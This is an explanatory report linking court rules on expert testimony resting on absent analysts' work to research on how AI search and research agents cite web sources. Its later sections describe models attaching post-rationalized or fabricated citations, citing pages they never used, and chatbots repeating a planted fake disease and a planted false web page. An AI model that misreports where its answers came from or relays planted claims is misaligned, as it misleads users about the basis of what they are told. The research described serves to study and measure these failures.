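The Court then applied the new rule to crime laboratories. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), prosecutors used signed certificates to prove that a powder was cocaine and did not call the analysts. Massachusetts argued that neutral scientific testing deserved a different rule. The Court disagreed, because analysts can cheat or make mistakes, and a defendant may want to ask which tests they ran and whether they had the skill to interpret the results. In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), a drunk-driving case, the state sent a second analyst to present the blood-alcohol result of a colleague who was on unpaid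 leave. The Court held that this testimony was not enough, because the second analyst knew the laboratory and the type of test but could not tell the jury what the colleague had done or whether misconduct explained the leave.

In both cases the prosecutors simply presented an absent analyst's findings. Cases are harder to decide when the testifying expert has her own opinion and cites the absent person's words as its basis.

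### The gang expert in *Mejia*

In June 2003, members of the gang MS-13 carried out two drive-by shootings on Long Island, wounding three people. To convict Ledwin Castro and David Vasquez, prosecutors had to prove, among other things, that the gang engaged in acts and threats of murder. They called Hector Alicea, a New York State Police investigator, as an expert. He told the jury that MS-13 had committed between 18 and 23 murders on Long Island in about five years, and that it taxed outsiders who sold drugs in bars it controlled.

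On cross-examination, the defence asked about his sources. A gang member in custody had told him about the tax during the same investigation. He had read about the gang's early drug sales in articles and other officers' reports. He had found its links to Mexican drug cartels on the internet, from a source he could not name "off the top of my head". He thought it was a reporter's story that drew on a conversation with law enforcement, which would mean that a police expert was repeating to the jury what another officer had told a journalist.

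In *United States v. Mejia*, Hall (2008), writing for the federal appeals court that covers New York, did not dispute Alicea's qualifications. Alicea had interviewed more than a hundred MS-13 members, and he met Rule 703's test of reasonable reliance because police officers reasonably rely on hearsay when they study gangs. But an expert must also apply his experience and a sound method to the material he collects. The court found that Alicea "did not analyze his source materials so much as repeat their contents". He described reading an article or being told something, rather than combining information from different sources to reach a conclusion.

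The court held that this repetition violated Rule 703. It also violated the Confrontation Clause when the source was a custodial interrogation, as it was for the drug tax. Castro and Vasquez, who had been sentenced to 60 years or more, got a new trial because Alicea's figure was the only direct evidence that the gang had killed anyone.

Hall also described testimony that would have been proper. An officer could explain how graffiti near a body identifies the killer as a member of MS-13. The officer could also compare autopsy reports already in evidence with the gang's usual methods. Jurors would then have the facts from one source and the interpretation from another, and could doubt either one.

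The *Mejia* test identifies what is wrong with an expert who acts as a conduit, but it measures the work he has done on his sources, which isn't quite the same as vetting them. An expert who blends five bad articles into his own theory might do better under the test than one who accurately repeats a good article, so courts have to use other rules to deal with the bad articles.

### The split in *Williams*

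Police in Illinois sent swabs from a rape victim, L. J., to a private laboratory, which sent back a DNA profile. Sandra Lambatos, a state analyst, searched a police database and matched the profile to a man named Sandy Williams. She testified to the match at his trial. She also told the court that the profile came from L. J.'s swabs, though she had no first-hand knowledge of this and nobody from the private laboratory appeared.

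She compared the two profiles herself, and the defence could question her about that comparison. But she was only passing along someone else's statement that linked the profile to the victim.

In *Williams v. Illinois* (2012), four justices saw no confrontation problem. In their view, the laboratory's statement was a premise that Lambatos had assumed, and it came in only to explain her reasoning to the judge, who was trying the case without a jury, not to prove anything. The other five justices rejected this because, unless the profile really came from L. J., a match with Williams was not evidence about the rape. Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, would have let Lambatos testify that the profiles matched and that, if the laboratory had properly tested the victim's swab, the match would link Williams to the assault. In Kagan's view, Lambatos could not state as fact that the laboratory had done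 so.

Williams still lost because Justice Thomas, one of the five, considered the laboratory's report too informal to be testimonial and voted to uphold the conviction. No test had a majority. Over the next decade, courts in Maine and Tennessee followed the four justices, while those in Delaware, Massachusetts and California followed the five. According to *Smith v. Arizona*, a summary for practitioners from the UNC School of Government, Arizona and North Carolina let substitute analysts testify on the theory that the absent colleague's report only explained the basis of the substitute's opinion.

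### Background knowledge and the facts of the case

Courts kept hearing from gang experts, and some considered how directly the testimony concerned the defendants. In *Cazares*, a Los Angeles police lieutenant had talked to at least 200 members of the Avenues gang. Judge Piersol held that the lieutenant could describe the gang's general hostility to black residents moving into its neighbourhood, but could not cite gang members and fellow officers to single out three of the defendants as especially violent and influential. The convictions stood because the remark was brief and the other evidence was strong.

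The California Supreme Court's *People v. Sanchez* (2016) turned this kind of distinction into a rule. Police in Santa Ana had arrested Marcos Sanchez after he ran through an apartment, and a loaded gun and packaged drugs turned up below its bathroom window. Prosecutors argued that he had acted for the Delhi street gang. Their expert, Detective David Stow, had worked on more than 500 gang investigations but had never met Sanchez. He based his opinion that Sanchez was a member largely on other officers' records of five earlier encounters. In one, Sanchez had supposedly said he had spent four years "kicking it" with people from Delhi.

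The court distinguished background information from case-specific facts. Background information is general knowledge that the expert's field accepts or that her own experience supports. She may pass it on even though she learned it from other people, since no physician can repeat every medical experiment. Case-specific facts concern the particular events and people in the trial. A witness with personal knowledge must normally prove them, unless a hearsay exception applies. The expert can then assume those facts in answering a hypothetical question and explain what they mean.

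In one of the court's examples, a person who measured the skid marks at an accident tells the jury they were fifteen feet long. An expert explains how tyres leave such marks, gives the equation for estimating speed from them, and may then give her opinion that the car was going 80 miles an hour. In another example, a witness or a photograph shows that a man has a diamond tattoo on his arm, and a gang expert explains that a certain gang uses the diamond as its symbol.

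Stow had supplied the case-specific facts himself, from police records. The trial judge told jurors to decide whether the information Stow relied on was true, but also not to treat the police records as proof of it. The California Supreme Court saw no logical way to follow both instructions. It held that when any expert relates case-specific out-of-court statements and treats them as true, the statements are hearsay. This part of the ruling interprets California's evidence law, so it isn't limited to prosecution witnesses. When a prosecution expert relates testimonial statements, *Crawford* also applies. The court reversed the gang findings against Sanchez.

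The line between the two categories is useful, but it sorts claims by subject, not quality. For example, the unsigned report's claim about spinal damage is general, but that doesn't make it reliable. The background category works because it relies on a field to have vetted the claims in it.

That assumption is fair for medicine but shakier for gangs, where the experts are largely police officers who train one another. Hall found it "a little too convenient" when the government's expert on the facts it must prove is also one of its investigators. California courts might well have treated Alicea's claim about MS-13's drug tax as background, since it described how the gang operates in general. But asking the *Mejia* question would reveal that the claim came from one man in custody.

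### *Smith v. Arizona* and the argument from truth

In December 2019, police searched a shed in Yuma County, Arizona, and found Jason Smith with what looked like a large quantity of drugs. Elizabeth Rast, an analyst at the state crime laboratory, tested eight items, typed up notes and signed a report. Three weeks before the trial, prosecutors replaced her as a witness because she had left the laboratory for unexplained reasons. Her substitute, Greggory Longoni, had no previous connection with the case. Prosecutors said he would offer an "independent opinion" and was "expected to have the same conclusion".

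Longoni took the jury through Rast's records item by item. When the prosecutor asked whether she had run a blank, a check that the equipment was clean, he answered, "According to the notes, yes." He then gave his opinion on four of the items, and each time it matched hers.

The Arizona courts upheld Smith's conviction, reasoning much as the four justices had in *Williams*. The U.S. Supreme Court set that judgment aside. All nine justices agreed on the result, and seven agreed on the main reason. Kagan, now writing for the majority, explained that reason roughly as follows.

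1. Longoni's opinion that an item was marijuana rested on Rast's statements that she had run certain tests, in a certain way, with certain results.
2. Those statements support his opinion only if they are true. If Rast had made them up, his opinion would be worth nothing.
3. Jurors who accept the opinion on this basis must therefore accept Rast's statements too.
4. A party that presents a statement so that jurors will believe it is offering it for its truth, whatever the state's evidence rules call it.
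5. The statements are therefore hearsay. If they are also testimonial, the accused has a right to question Rast.

The Court contrasted this with *Tennessee v. Street* (1985), in which a murder defendant claimed that a sheriff had read him an accomplice's confession and forced him to repeat it. Prosecutors had the accomplice's confession read out to show how much it differed from the defendant's. This comparison would have worked even if the accomplice's confession was false.

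Experts like Longoni can still testify about some matters. He could describe how his laboratory normally handles drugs, because he knew that firsthand. He could also answer a hypothetical question about what certain test results would mean, as long as the prosecution separately proved that somebody had obtained those results.

### Does the argument hold?

The second step is hard to dispute on these facts. Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, attacked the claim that follows it, that basis testimony necessarily comes in for its truth. He called that "just plain wrong" because the testimony is used to help jurors decide how much weight the expert's opinion deserves.

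He has a point, because jurors could use Rast's results to check Longoni's reasoning without deciding whether the results were genuine. They could ask whether a chemical colour test and a look through a microscope are enough to identify marijuana, much as one can check the addition on a bill without knowing whether the prices are right. But this would tell them only that the item is marijuana if the results are right. To convict Smith, they had to accept that the results were right, and they had only Rast's word for that. So the argument holds where no other evidence proves the results. If there is such evidence, the prosecution can ask the expert a hypothetical question and doesn't need the absent person's statement.

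Alito also supposed that the majority didn't trust jurors to obey a limiting instruction, which would go against a long series of decisions. But even if jurors had obeyed it, Longoni's opinion would have been left unsupported, as with the doctor's laboratory report.

His practical complaint is stronger. The ruling pushes prosecution experts back towards the hypothetical questions the 1975 rules had made unnecessary, and he gave examples of how bad these could get. At the trial of President Garfield's assassin, a lawyer asked a psychiatrist to assume, in a single question, that the man had hereditary insanity, believed God had commanded the shooting and was calm afterwards. In a California case, the question ran to 83 pages of transcript. Longoni would have needed a much shorter question, but somebody would still have had to prove what Rast did.

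Even Justice Alito thought Longoni's testimony went too far. He read Rule 703 as allowing an expert to state conclusions based on a colleague's notes, but not to testify that the colleague followed the laboratory's procedures if the expert wasn't there.

### What the Court left open

The justices sent the question of whether Rast's records were testimonial back to Arizona's courts. The majority suggested that the answer depends on why she made each document. Analysts write some notes to meet accreditation requirements, for internal quality control or simply as reminders to themselves, and the majority said such notes would not be testimonial. Justice Neil Gorsuch doubted the whole approach, asking whose purpose matters and how a judge should identify the main one among several. *Smith v. Arizona*, a 2024 comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that the records were very probably testimonial,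 because Rast would never have made them without the prosecution. The request to her laboratory named Smith, listed the charges and mentioned that a court had set a trial.

Under the same inquiry, most of what an expert ordinarily reads falls outside the Confrontation Clause. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that books, journals, surveys and scientific studies raise no serious confrontation issue because people don't generally write them as evidence for a trial. This is true whether or not they are accurate, so courts must rely on the rules on expert reliability to keep out a careless study.

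Massachusetts has extended *Smith* further than the other states considered here. Prosecutors there accused Elana Gordon, a lawyer, of passing 61 strips of the opioid medicine Suboxone to a prisoner by pretending they were legal papers. An analyst, Kimberly Dunlap, tested one strip and then left her job at the laboratory. Carrie LaBelle, a supervisor who had checked Dunlap's file in a routine review, testified in her place that the data supported Dunlap's conclusion.

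LaBelle knew more about the case than Longoni had known about his, but Wendlandt still found that her opinion wasn't independent. The court held that Dunlap's notes were testimonial, since she would have expected prosecutors to use them. The printout from the testing instrument was not hearsay, because a machine had produced it, but LaBelle also relied on Dunlap's account of the procedures behind it. Nobody had explained why the laboratory didn't test one of the other sixty strips. The court vacated the conviction.

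Results elsewhere vary. Maine's highest court, which had once accepted the theory that *Smith* rejected, vacated a drug-trafficking conviction in a case where a toxicologist had testified about tests other people had performed (Ankney, 2025, *Maine Supreme Judicial Court Vacates Conviction Based on Confrontation Clause*). In Arizona, an appeals court upheld the conviction in *State v. Fordson* (McMurdie, 2024) because the defendant had not objected to the substitute expert at trial and the court found no fundamental error. In another case after *Smith*, the Arizona Court of Appeals (2024) cited as analogous its earlier ruling that the notes of technicians who prepared a DNA profile were not testimonial.

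Sharp expects the next big disputes to come from laboratories where teams handle the evidence. If one person logs a sample, another prepares it and a third runs the machine, the analyst who interprets the output depends on all of them. Courts will have to decide how many of these people must testify.

### Relying on a source without reciting it

Alito raised the more general objection that if the law made experts verify everything, no one could testify as an expert. That objection goes back at least to John Henry Wigmore's 1904 treatise on evidence. Wigmore wrote that no professional can know from personal observation "more than a minute fraction of the data" he has to treat as true every day.

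This is true, but it is mainly an argument for letting experts rely on general knowledge, which both *Sanchez* and *Smith* allow. Many people have had the chance to check the textbook a chemist relies on for how methamphetamine behaves in a test, but Longoni relied on Rast's notes from one afternoon's work, and only Rast could answer questions about that work.

As a compromise on the second kind of borrowing, some lawyers would let the expert rely on the absent person's statement as long as she doesn't recite it. Massachusetts used a version of this for decades. *Section 703. Bases of opinion testimony by experts* (2026), in the Massachusetts Guide to Evidence, explains that an expert there can base an opinion on material that would be admissible but isn't in evidence. She ordinarily can't describe that material when questioned by her own side, but the opposing lawyer may bring it out on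 cross-examination. Ben Golden, a law professor who co-wrote a brief in Gordon's case, told Law360 that experts should still be allowed to rely on material without reciting it, even when it is testimonial hearsay. He agreed with a concurring opinion in the case that the majority had gone too far.

The compromise keeps jurors from hearing persuasive detail from somebody they can't see, and it lets the defence decide whether to open the subject. But if LaBelle had said only that the strip was Suboxone, her opinion would have depended on Dunlap just as much, and the jurors would have been less likely to notice. In a case like that, the compromise makes what the expert borrowed look like her own knowledge. The Massachusetts court accepted this reasoning. It now bars a prosecution expert's opinion that depends on an absent analyst's testimonial statements, even if the expert never repeats them.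 The ban does not extend to civil cases or to experts called by the defence.

A witness's absence is less of a problem when the testifying expert can repeat the important step. Under the Massachusetts Guide to Evidence, a substitute medical examiner may still give a cause of death based on an absent colleague's autopsy file. The defence can use the photographs in the file to challenge her reading of the injuries. But she relies on the colleague for some facts, such as whose body is in the photographs, so the exception is slightly hard to reconcile with the *Gordon* ruling.

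Under *Sanchez*, an expert may tell the jury in general terms what kind of material she used and where it came from, without presenting its case-specific contents as fact. This compromise is better than silence because jurors can give less weight to an opinion that rests on one article in an obscure journal. But the description is useful only if it includes the material's weaknesses. "I reviewed the records in the file" makes the expert sound diligent without telling jurors whether the records are reliable.

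The table below lists the main tests since 1994. *Williams* has no row because no test in it won a majority. Testimony that passes one test may still fail another. The tests from *Crawford*, *Smith* and *Gordon* restrict only the prosecution.

| What the judge asks | Case or rule | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do experts have good grounds to rely on this type of material? | *Paoli* (1994) | A doctor uses other physicians' records | A doctor uses a symptom checklist that the plaintiffs filled in for the lawsuit |
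| Does the material help jurors assess the opinion by substantially more than it may prejudice them? | Rule 703, as amended in 2000 | A surgeon mentions the blood test that led her to rule out an infection | A physician repeats an unsigned report and adds no reasoning |
| Can the expert assess and defend the work she borrows? | *Dura* (2002) | A physician uses an X-ray in a diagnosis | A hydrogeologist vouches for modelling choices he can't evaluate |
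| Did the speaker make the statement mainly for use in a prosecution? | *Crawford* (2004) and *Davis* (2006) | A chemist cites a journal article | Prosecutors submit a certificate that a powder is cocaine, without the analyst |
| Did the expert apply expertise to the source or merely transmit it? | *Mejia* (2008) | An officer interprets graffiti found near a body | An officer repeats a detainee's account of a drug tax |
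| Is the borrowed claim general background or a fact of this case? | *Sanchez* (2016) | An expert explains that a gang uses a diamond as its symbol | An expert reports from police files that the defendant admitted spending time with the gang |
| Does the statement support the opinion only if it is true? | *Smith* (2024) | An expert cites a gang member's false confession as a sign of loyalty | A substitute analyst relays an absent colleague's laboratory notes |
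| Does the opinion depend on an absent analyst's testimonial statements, even if the jury never hears them? | *Gordon* (2025) | A second chemist tests another strip herself | A supervisor identifies the drug from the first analyst's file |

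## How retrieval systems turn web pages into cited answers, from 2020

A lawyer can ask an expert what she read and what she did with it. An AI system's explanation of how it reached an answer may be wrong, so researchers instead trace what happens to a web page at each step in the system.

The language models of the late 2010s answered questions from memory, that is, from whatever training had left in their parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Developers couldn't easily update this memory or find out where a fact in it came from. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, added a search step. They split a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and turned each passage into a list of numbers. The system did the same with each question and looked for the passages whose numbers matched best.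 A language model then read the question along with the best few passages, typically five or ten, and wrote an answer. In one version, the probability of an answer was roughly a weighted sum over those passages:

P(answer | question) ≈ Σ P(passage | question) × P(answer | question, passage)

P(passage | question) depends on how well the passage matches the question, and P(answer | question, passage) is how likely the model is to write that answer after reading the passage. Neither probability depends on whether the passage's author was right. This was tolerable with Wikipedia, whose editors do some vetting, but later systems applied the same idea to the open web.

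Lewis and colleagues hoped that retrieval would help show where an answer came from, since people can inspect the retrieved passages. But the model could still answer from what it had learned in training. On a set of real questions from Google users, it gave the right answer 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained that answer.

### Support as the standard

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues proposed a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources. Given a sentence *s* and a passage *P*, a rater judges whether an ordinary reader would accept "According to P, s". The rater must first work out what the sentence means in context. If a chatbot's reply about George Harrison includes "he was 25 years old", the full claim is that Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. A paragraph with his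 birth date and the album's release date supports this, even if it doesn't state his age. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left the quality of the source out of the test and suggested that other measures could cover it.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a system built at DeepMind from a model with 280 billion parameters. GopherCite searched Google and backed each answer with a quotation, which the software could force to be word for word. Human raters found its answers both plausible and supported for 80% of questions in a set asking for facts and 67% in a set asking for explanations.

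The team then tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. It also answered that firemen "burn" houses containing controversial books, based on a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters judged 59.3% of its answers on this test plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. Menick and colleagues concluded that "not all claims supported by evidence are true", and noted that their system passed documents to the model regardless of their source.

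They also saw a problem with requiring quotations at all. Hardly anyone has published a page explaining that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a model that must quote something has little to support the true answer.

Answer engines and research agents have since brought these methods to the public. Google's *AI features and your website* presents AI Overviews as a way to get the gist of a complicated question and start exploring links. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that plans the research and sends subagents to search in parallel.

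### What happens to a page on the way

Suppose a company sells a sleep supplement. On its product page, dated 2021, the company reports that people fell asleep "up to 40% faster" in a pilot study of 30 customers, and discloses in a note at the bottom that it paid for the study. Four bloggers repeat the claim without checking it. Years later, someone asks an AI search tool whether the supplement works.

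The system usually starts by rewriting the question. GopherCite sent the user's words to Google unchanged, but newer systems often break a question into several. In Search Engine Journal's account of AI Overviews, Google search director Nikola Todorovic calls this "query fan-out", in which the system searches for several sub-questions at once and merges the results into one answer. The rewriting affects which pages turn up. If "does it work?" becomes a search for the brand name and "fall asleep faster", the results will favour pages that repeat the seller's claims over a general review of sleep supplements. Instructions can also get garbled between agents. When Anthropic's lead agent asked for research on "the semiconductor shortage", one subagent studied the 2021 crisis in car chips while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains.

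Next, the system searches for matching text. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, point out that a similarity search for "Treatment X reduces symptom Y" finds papers that mention both X and Y, whether they confirm the effect, refute it or study something else. A good match therefore doesn't show whether a paper supports the claim.

Commercial search engines also rank pages by other signals, some meant to reflect quality, but publishers can learn to exploit these. Anthropic's testers noticed that early agents consistently chose content farms, sites that produce pages mainly to rank well in searches, over lower-ranked academic PDFs and personal blogs. Adding advice about source quality to the agents' instructions helped.

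Ranking also reduces a huge number of pages to a handful, which may share an origin. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) retrieved five Wikipedia passages for each of 499 questions. For 186 of those questions, all five passages came from the same document. Copies on the open web are harder to recognise because they sit on different sites. The seller's page and the four blogs could easily take all five places, since they share the wording that matches the query.

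Many systems then give the model pieces of pages instead of whole pages. Systems that search a fixed collection like Wikipedia cut up the pages before the search. A piece from the middle of the seller's page would contain the 40% figure but not the date at the top or the funding note at the bottom. Retraction notices can get lost in the same way, because a passage from a retracted article's results section may read just as it did before the retraction. Developers often attach the page's title to every piece, and they could avoid some of this loss by also attaching the author and date where the page gives them.

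The system also has to choose what to use. GopherCite drafted up to 64 answers to a question, and a second model, trained on the raters' preferences, picked the best. The raters wanted supported answers, so this favoured claims backed by a good quotation. A claim of "up to 40% faster" gives the system more to quote than a statement that nobody has properly tested the supplement, so answers tend to omit the lack of evidence.

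When the model writes the answer, it condenses the passages it has selected. "Up to 40% faster in a pilot study of 30 customers" can become "about 40% faster", because the rest takes up space and doesn't directly answer the question. The model may also blend several passages with what it learned in training, so the resulting sentence has no single source.

Finally, the system attaches citations, either while writing the answer or afterwards. In Anthropic's design, a separate "CitationAgent" receives the documents and the finished report and works out where the citations belong. Citations can be wrong even when the content is right. Rasheed and colleagues describe a chemistry agent that planned correct syntheses but credited the reaction conditions to papers that had used different catalysts or starting materials. Some systems also fabricate sources, which is a different problem from passing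 along unvetted ones. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that 3% to 13% of the web addresses these systems cited probably never existed.

Every link in the supplement answer works. The user sees five site names but cannot tell from the answer that the seller paid for the study or that the blogs copied the seller.

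### Summaries of summaries

A research agent repeats much of this process several times. In Anthropic's system, each subagent condenses what it finds, and the lead agent writes its report from these condensed findings. The lead agent is in a similar position to the substitute analyst in *Smith v. Arizona*, who had a colleague's notes but hadn't seen the tests.

Losses add up over these rounds. If each summary keeps the words "in a pilot study of 30 customers" four times out of five (a rate chosen only for illustration), those words survive a blog post, a subagent's notes and a final report about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). The 40% figure is much more likely to survive because it answers the question. The agent can restore the missing words only by going back to the seller's page.

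According to Rasheed and colleagues, compressing an agent's working notes helps it avoid repeating searches but doesn't preserve which evidence supports which claim. Some systems add a reviewer agent to catch errors, but the reviewer often sees the same evidence as the writer, so it can check the report against the notes but can't tell whether the notes are accurate.

In an experiment consistent with this, Onweller and colleagues raised an agent's limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150. The share of claims that the cited pages supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, although nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. The experiment didn't isolate repeated summarising as the cause, and Onweller and colleagues suspect that the models had too much material to keep track of.

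### What a citation certifies

Under the attribution standard, a citation is correct if "According to P, ..." accurately reports what the source P says. A correct citation therefore doesn't show that the claim itself is true. But an AI answer usually drops a phrase like "according to the seller", states the claim as fact and adds a small link.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, separate two properties of citations that earlier work had often confused. A citation is correct if the cited page supports the sentence, and faithful if the page also influenced the sentence. In their example, a model writes that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. The citation is correct, but it is faithful only if the model got the answer from the document. If the model instead drew the answer from its training and then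 found a page to match, they call the citation "post-rationalized".

This difference can matter to readers because a model that answers first and looks for a source afterwards tends to find pages that support its answer and pass over those that don't, much as an expert might settle on an opinion and then search the literature for support. Its answer may also stay the same after someone corrects the page. A reliable page that supports a sentence is still good evidence for it, however the model came to cite it.

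### Testing whether models use what they cite

Comparing an answer with its source can't show whether the source influenced it, so researchers change the sources and see what changes in the output. Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, which the company Cohere designed to give cited answers. They had it answer questions from five documents, took a short phrase from each answer, and added the phrase to a document that the model hadn't cited for it. Then they ran the question again. A phrase such as "Emperor penguin" at the end of an unrelated text doesn't support the answer, so a model that relies on meaning should ignore it.

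When the team planted the phrase in a randomly chosen document, the model cited that document in 12% of the cases where the phrase reappeared in its new answer. When they planted it in a document the model had considered relevant but hadn't cited, the figure was 57%. The paper's summary reports this as a lack of faithfulness in "up to 57% of the citations". But the figure comes from one model in a test designed to induce unfaithful citations, so it doesn't show that 57% of ordinary citations are attached after the fact.

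Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They added four words from that answer to the plot summary of an unrelated Batman episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still available. This happened with 9% to 15% of claims in three question sets based on Wikipedia, and with 2.9% in a set based on other web text.

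Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original, and one did slightly worse on the web text. This is to be expected, since the reward didn't depend on the citations. They acknowledge that their test can be read another way, because a model that cites a passage containing the planted words might just be following the instruction to answer from the passages.

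In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) avoided this ambiguity by choosing a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, and replacing it with a false one throughout the passages. A model that then gives the false date must have used the passages, while one that gives the true date has answered from memory. For example, when the edited passages gave 1866 as the start of the Seljuk Empire, one model still wrote 1037 and cited two of those passages.

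Across six open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of testable claims came from the model's memory rather than the passages. Within one family of models, this share generally rose with size. Among the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages. The share from memory depends on how far the false dates planted in the passages are from the true ones, because it is reasonable for a model to reject an absurd date. When the false dates were only two to five years off, the share fell from 8.2% to 4.6% for one model and from 13.3% to 8.5% for another. In about a quarter of its cases, the largest model gave the planted date but added the true one and warned that the source looked wrong, which tells the reader more than an ordinary citation does.

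Abbas and colleagues also tried automatic checkers that judge whether a passage supports a claim, but these did no better than chance at identifying claims that came from the model's memory. The paper attributes this to models choosing citations that agree with what they remember, which leaves no mismatch to detect. That makes sense for ordinary answers, but in this experiment the checkers missed claims even though the edited passages contradicted the remembered dates, so weak checkers are probably part of the explanation.

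van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model, Llama-3.1-8B, to see what makes it cite. They ran each question once with a document that answered it and once with an irrelevant one, then copied internal signals from one run into the other to find those that changed the model's tendency to cite. Much depended on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The signals for the answer itself mattered less than expected. By strengthening the parts of the model involved in citing, they restored more than 90% of the citations it had wrongly left out, with almost no effect on its answers. This suggests that citing can run alongside answering as a partly separate process, at least in one fairly small model given short factual questions.

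These experiments show that a model can cite a page that supports its answer without having used that page, and that training it to answer correctly won't necessarily fix this. They don't measure how often the leading commercial products do it.

A system that solved this problem could still pass along bad sources. In another test by Abbas and colleagues, a model read passages edited to date the first iPhone to 1967 and reported that year, with a citation that was both correct and faithful.

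| Answer | Does the cited page support it? | Did the page influence it? | Is the source fit to rely on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model remembers that Berlin is Germany's capital and cites an encyclopedia that agrees | Yes | No | Yes |
| A model dates the first iPhone to 1967 because the edited passages do | Yes | Yes | No |
| An AI tool repeats the seller's "up to 40% faster" word for word, from the seller's page | Yes | Yes | No |

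### Five citations and one source

Suppose the answer about the supplement cites the seller and all four blogs, and every citation is correct and faithful. Five sources seem to agree, and a reader might reasonably find that convincing.

Bayes' rule shows how much five independent pages making the same claim should convince a reader. Suppose the reader first gives the claim a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that each page is three times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 3. Each page then multiplies the odds by 3, so five multiply them by 3⁵, or 243. The new odds are 243 to 9, or 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%.

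But if the four blogs copied the seller, there is only one source, and the odds rise only from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%. A reader who counted each link as a separate source would be almost certain of the claim, even though it is probably false.

The 10% and the likelihood ratio of 3 are invented. "Independent" means that, whether the claim is true or false, what one writer publishes doesn't depend on what the others publish, as when five people each run their own test. The 25% figure assumes that the bloggers would have repeated whatever the seller wrote. Both figures assume that the search didn't choose the pages because they agreed, but a query in the seller's own words might well favor pages that agree. The ratio of 3 is generous to the seller, who has a reason to praise the product whether it works or not. If the seller would have made the claim either way, the ratio is 1 and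 the probability stays at 10%.

A copy can add some evidence if the person who made it did some vetting. If the bloggers sometimes reject false claims, so that each is 1.1 times as likely to repeat a true claim as a false one, the probability rises from 25% to about 33%. If instead one of them had independently tested the supplement and got the same result, and that result was also three times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false, there would be two real sources and the probability would be 50%. The answer would show the same five links in each case.

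## What tests and audits found behind AI answers, 2024 to 2026

Experiments with altered documents show that a model can cite a page it never used, but they don't show how often everyday products pass along bad sources. From 2024 to 2026, some researchers and journalists investigated this by planting a false claim online and watching which AI systems repeated it. Others collected thousands of ordinary answers and checked the pages they cited.

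### Two planted sources

In early 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented an eye condition called bixonimania. The team posted preprints (papers put online before peer review) about it and filled them with signs that they were fake. According to Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet*, the team made up the authors and their affiliations and credited the funding to the University of Fellowship of the Ring and the Galactic Triad.

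ChatGPT, Gemini and other chatbots described bixonimania, an invented disease, as real. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*, ChatGPT might have suggested it to someone who mentioned only sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids. A search for the disease's name could find little except the hoax, but many sound medical pages discuss sore eyes.

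The hoax then reached a peer-reviewed journal. *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease*, an article on Nurse.org, reports that three researchers at a medical institute in India cited the preprints as legitimate sources in *Cureus*, which Springer Nature publishes. *Cureus* retracted their paper in March 2026. Until then, anyone looking for a second source on bixonimania could find a peer-reviewed one. The newsletter aicentral reports that the retraction followed an inquiry from *Nature*, and that Osmanovic Thunström blames researchers who don't check the citations AI tools compile for them.

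The experiment shows that chatbots can present an invented disease as real even when the papers about it contain obvious jokes, but it gives no error rate. As aicentral points out, a viral thread took OpenAI's estimate of 40 million daily health queries to ChatGPT and misreported it as the number of people ChatGPT had diagnosed with bixonimania. The experiment also doesn't establish whether the chatbots found the preprints through a search or learned from them in training, and fixing one of these problems would not fix the other.

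In February 2026, BBC journalist Thomas Germain published one false page on his own website, and within a day some AI systems were repeating its claim as fact. Companies don't retrain their models that quickly, so the systems almost certainly found the claim through a search. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it as fact, which suggests that a system can search the web without presenting everything it finds as true. But Germain tested only one claim on one page, so his result can't show how often the other systems fail or whether Claude is generally harder to fool.

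Both tests also gave the systems few competing sources. Researchers call a question with little authoritative coverage a data void, and real propaganda can benefit from such gaps. Einarsson and colleagues cite a 2025 NewsGuard audit in which leading chatbots repeated claims from a Kremlin-linked network of websites in a third of the tested responses. Follow-up research attributed this mainly to data voids rather than wholesale contamination of the chatbots' sources. AI systems would probably repeat a planted page's claims less often if many reliable sites covered the same subject.

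Smithsonian Magazine and Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* both describe bixonimania as a diagnosis chatbots might have given "last year". A search for "bixonimania" can now find these and other articles about the hoax, so asking about it no longer tests whether a system can spot a fake without help.

### How often cited pages support the answer

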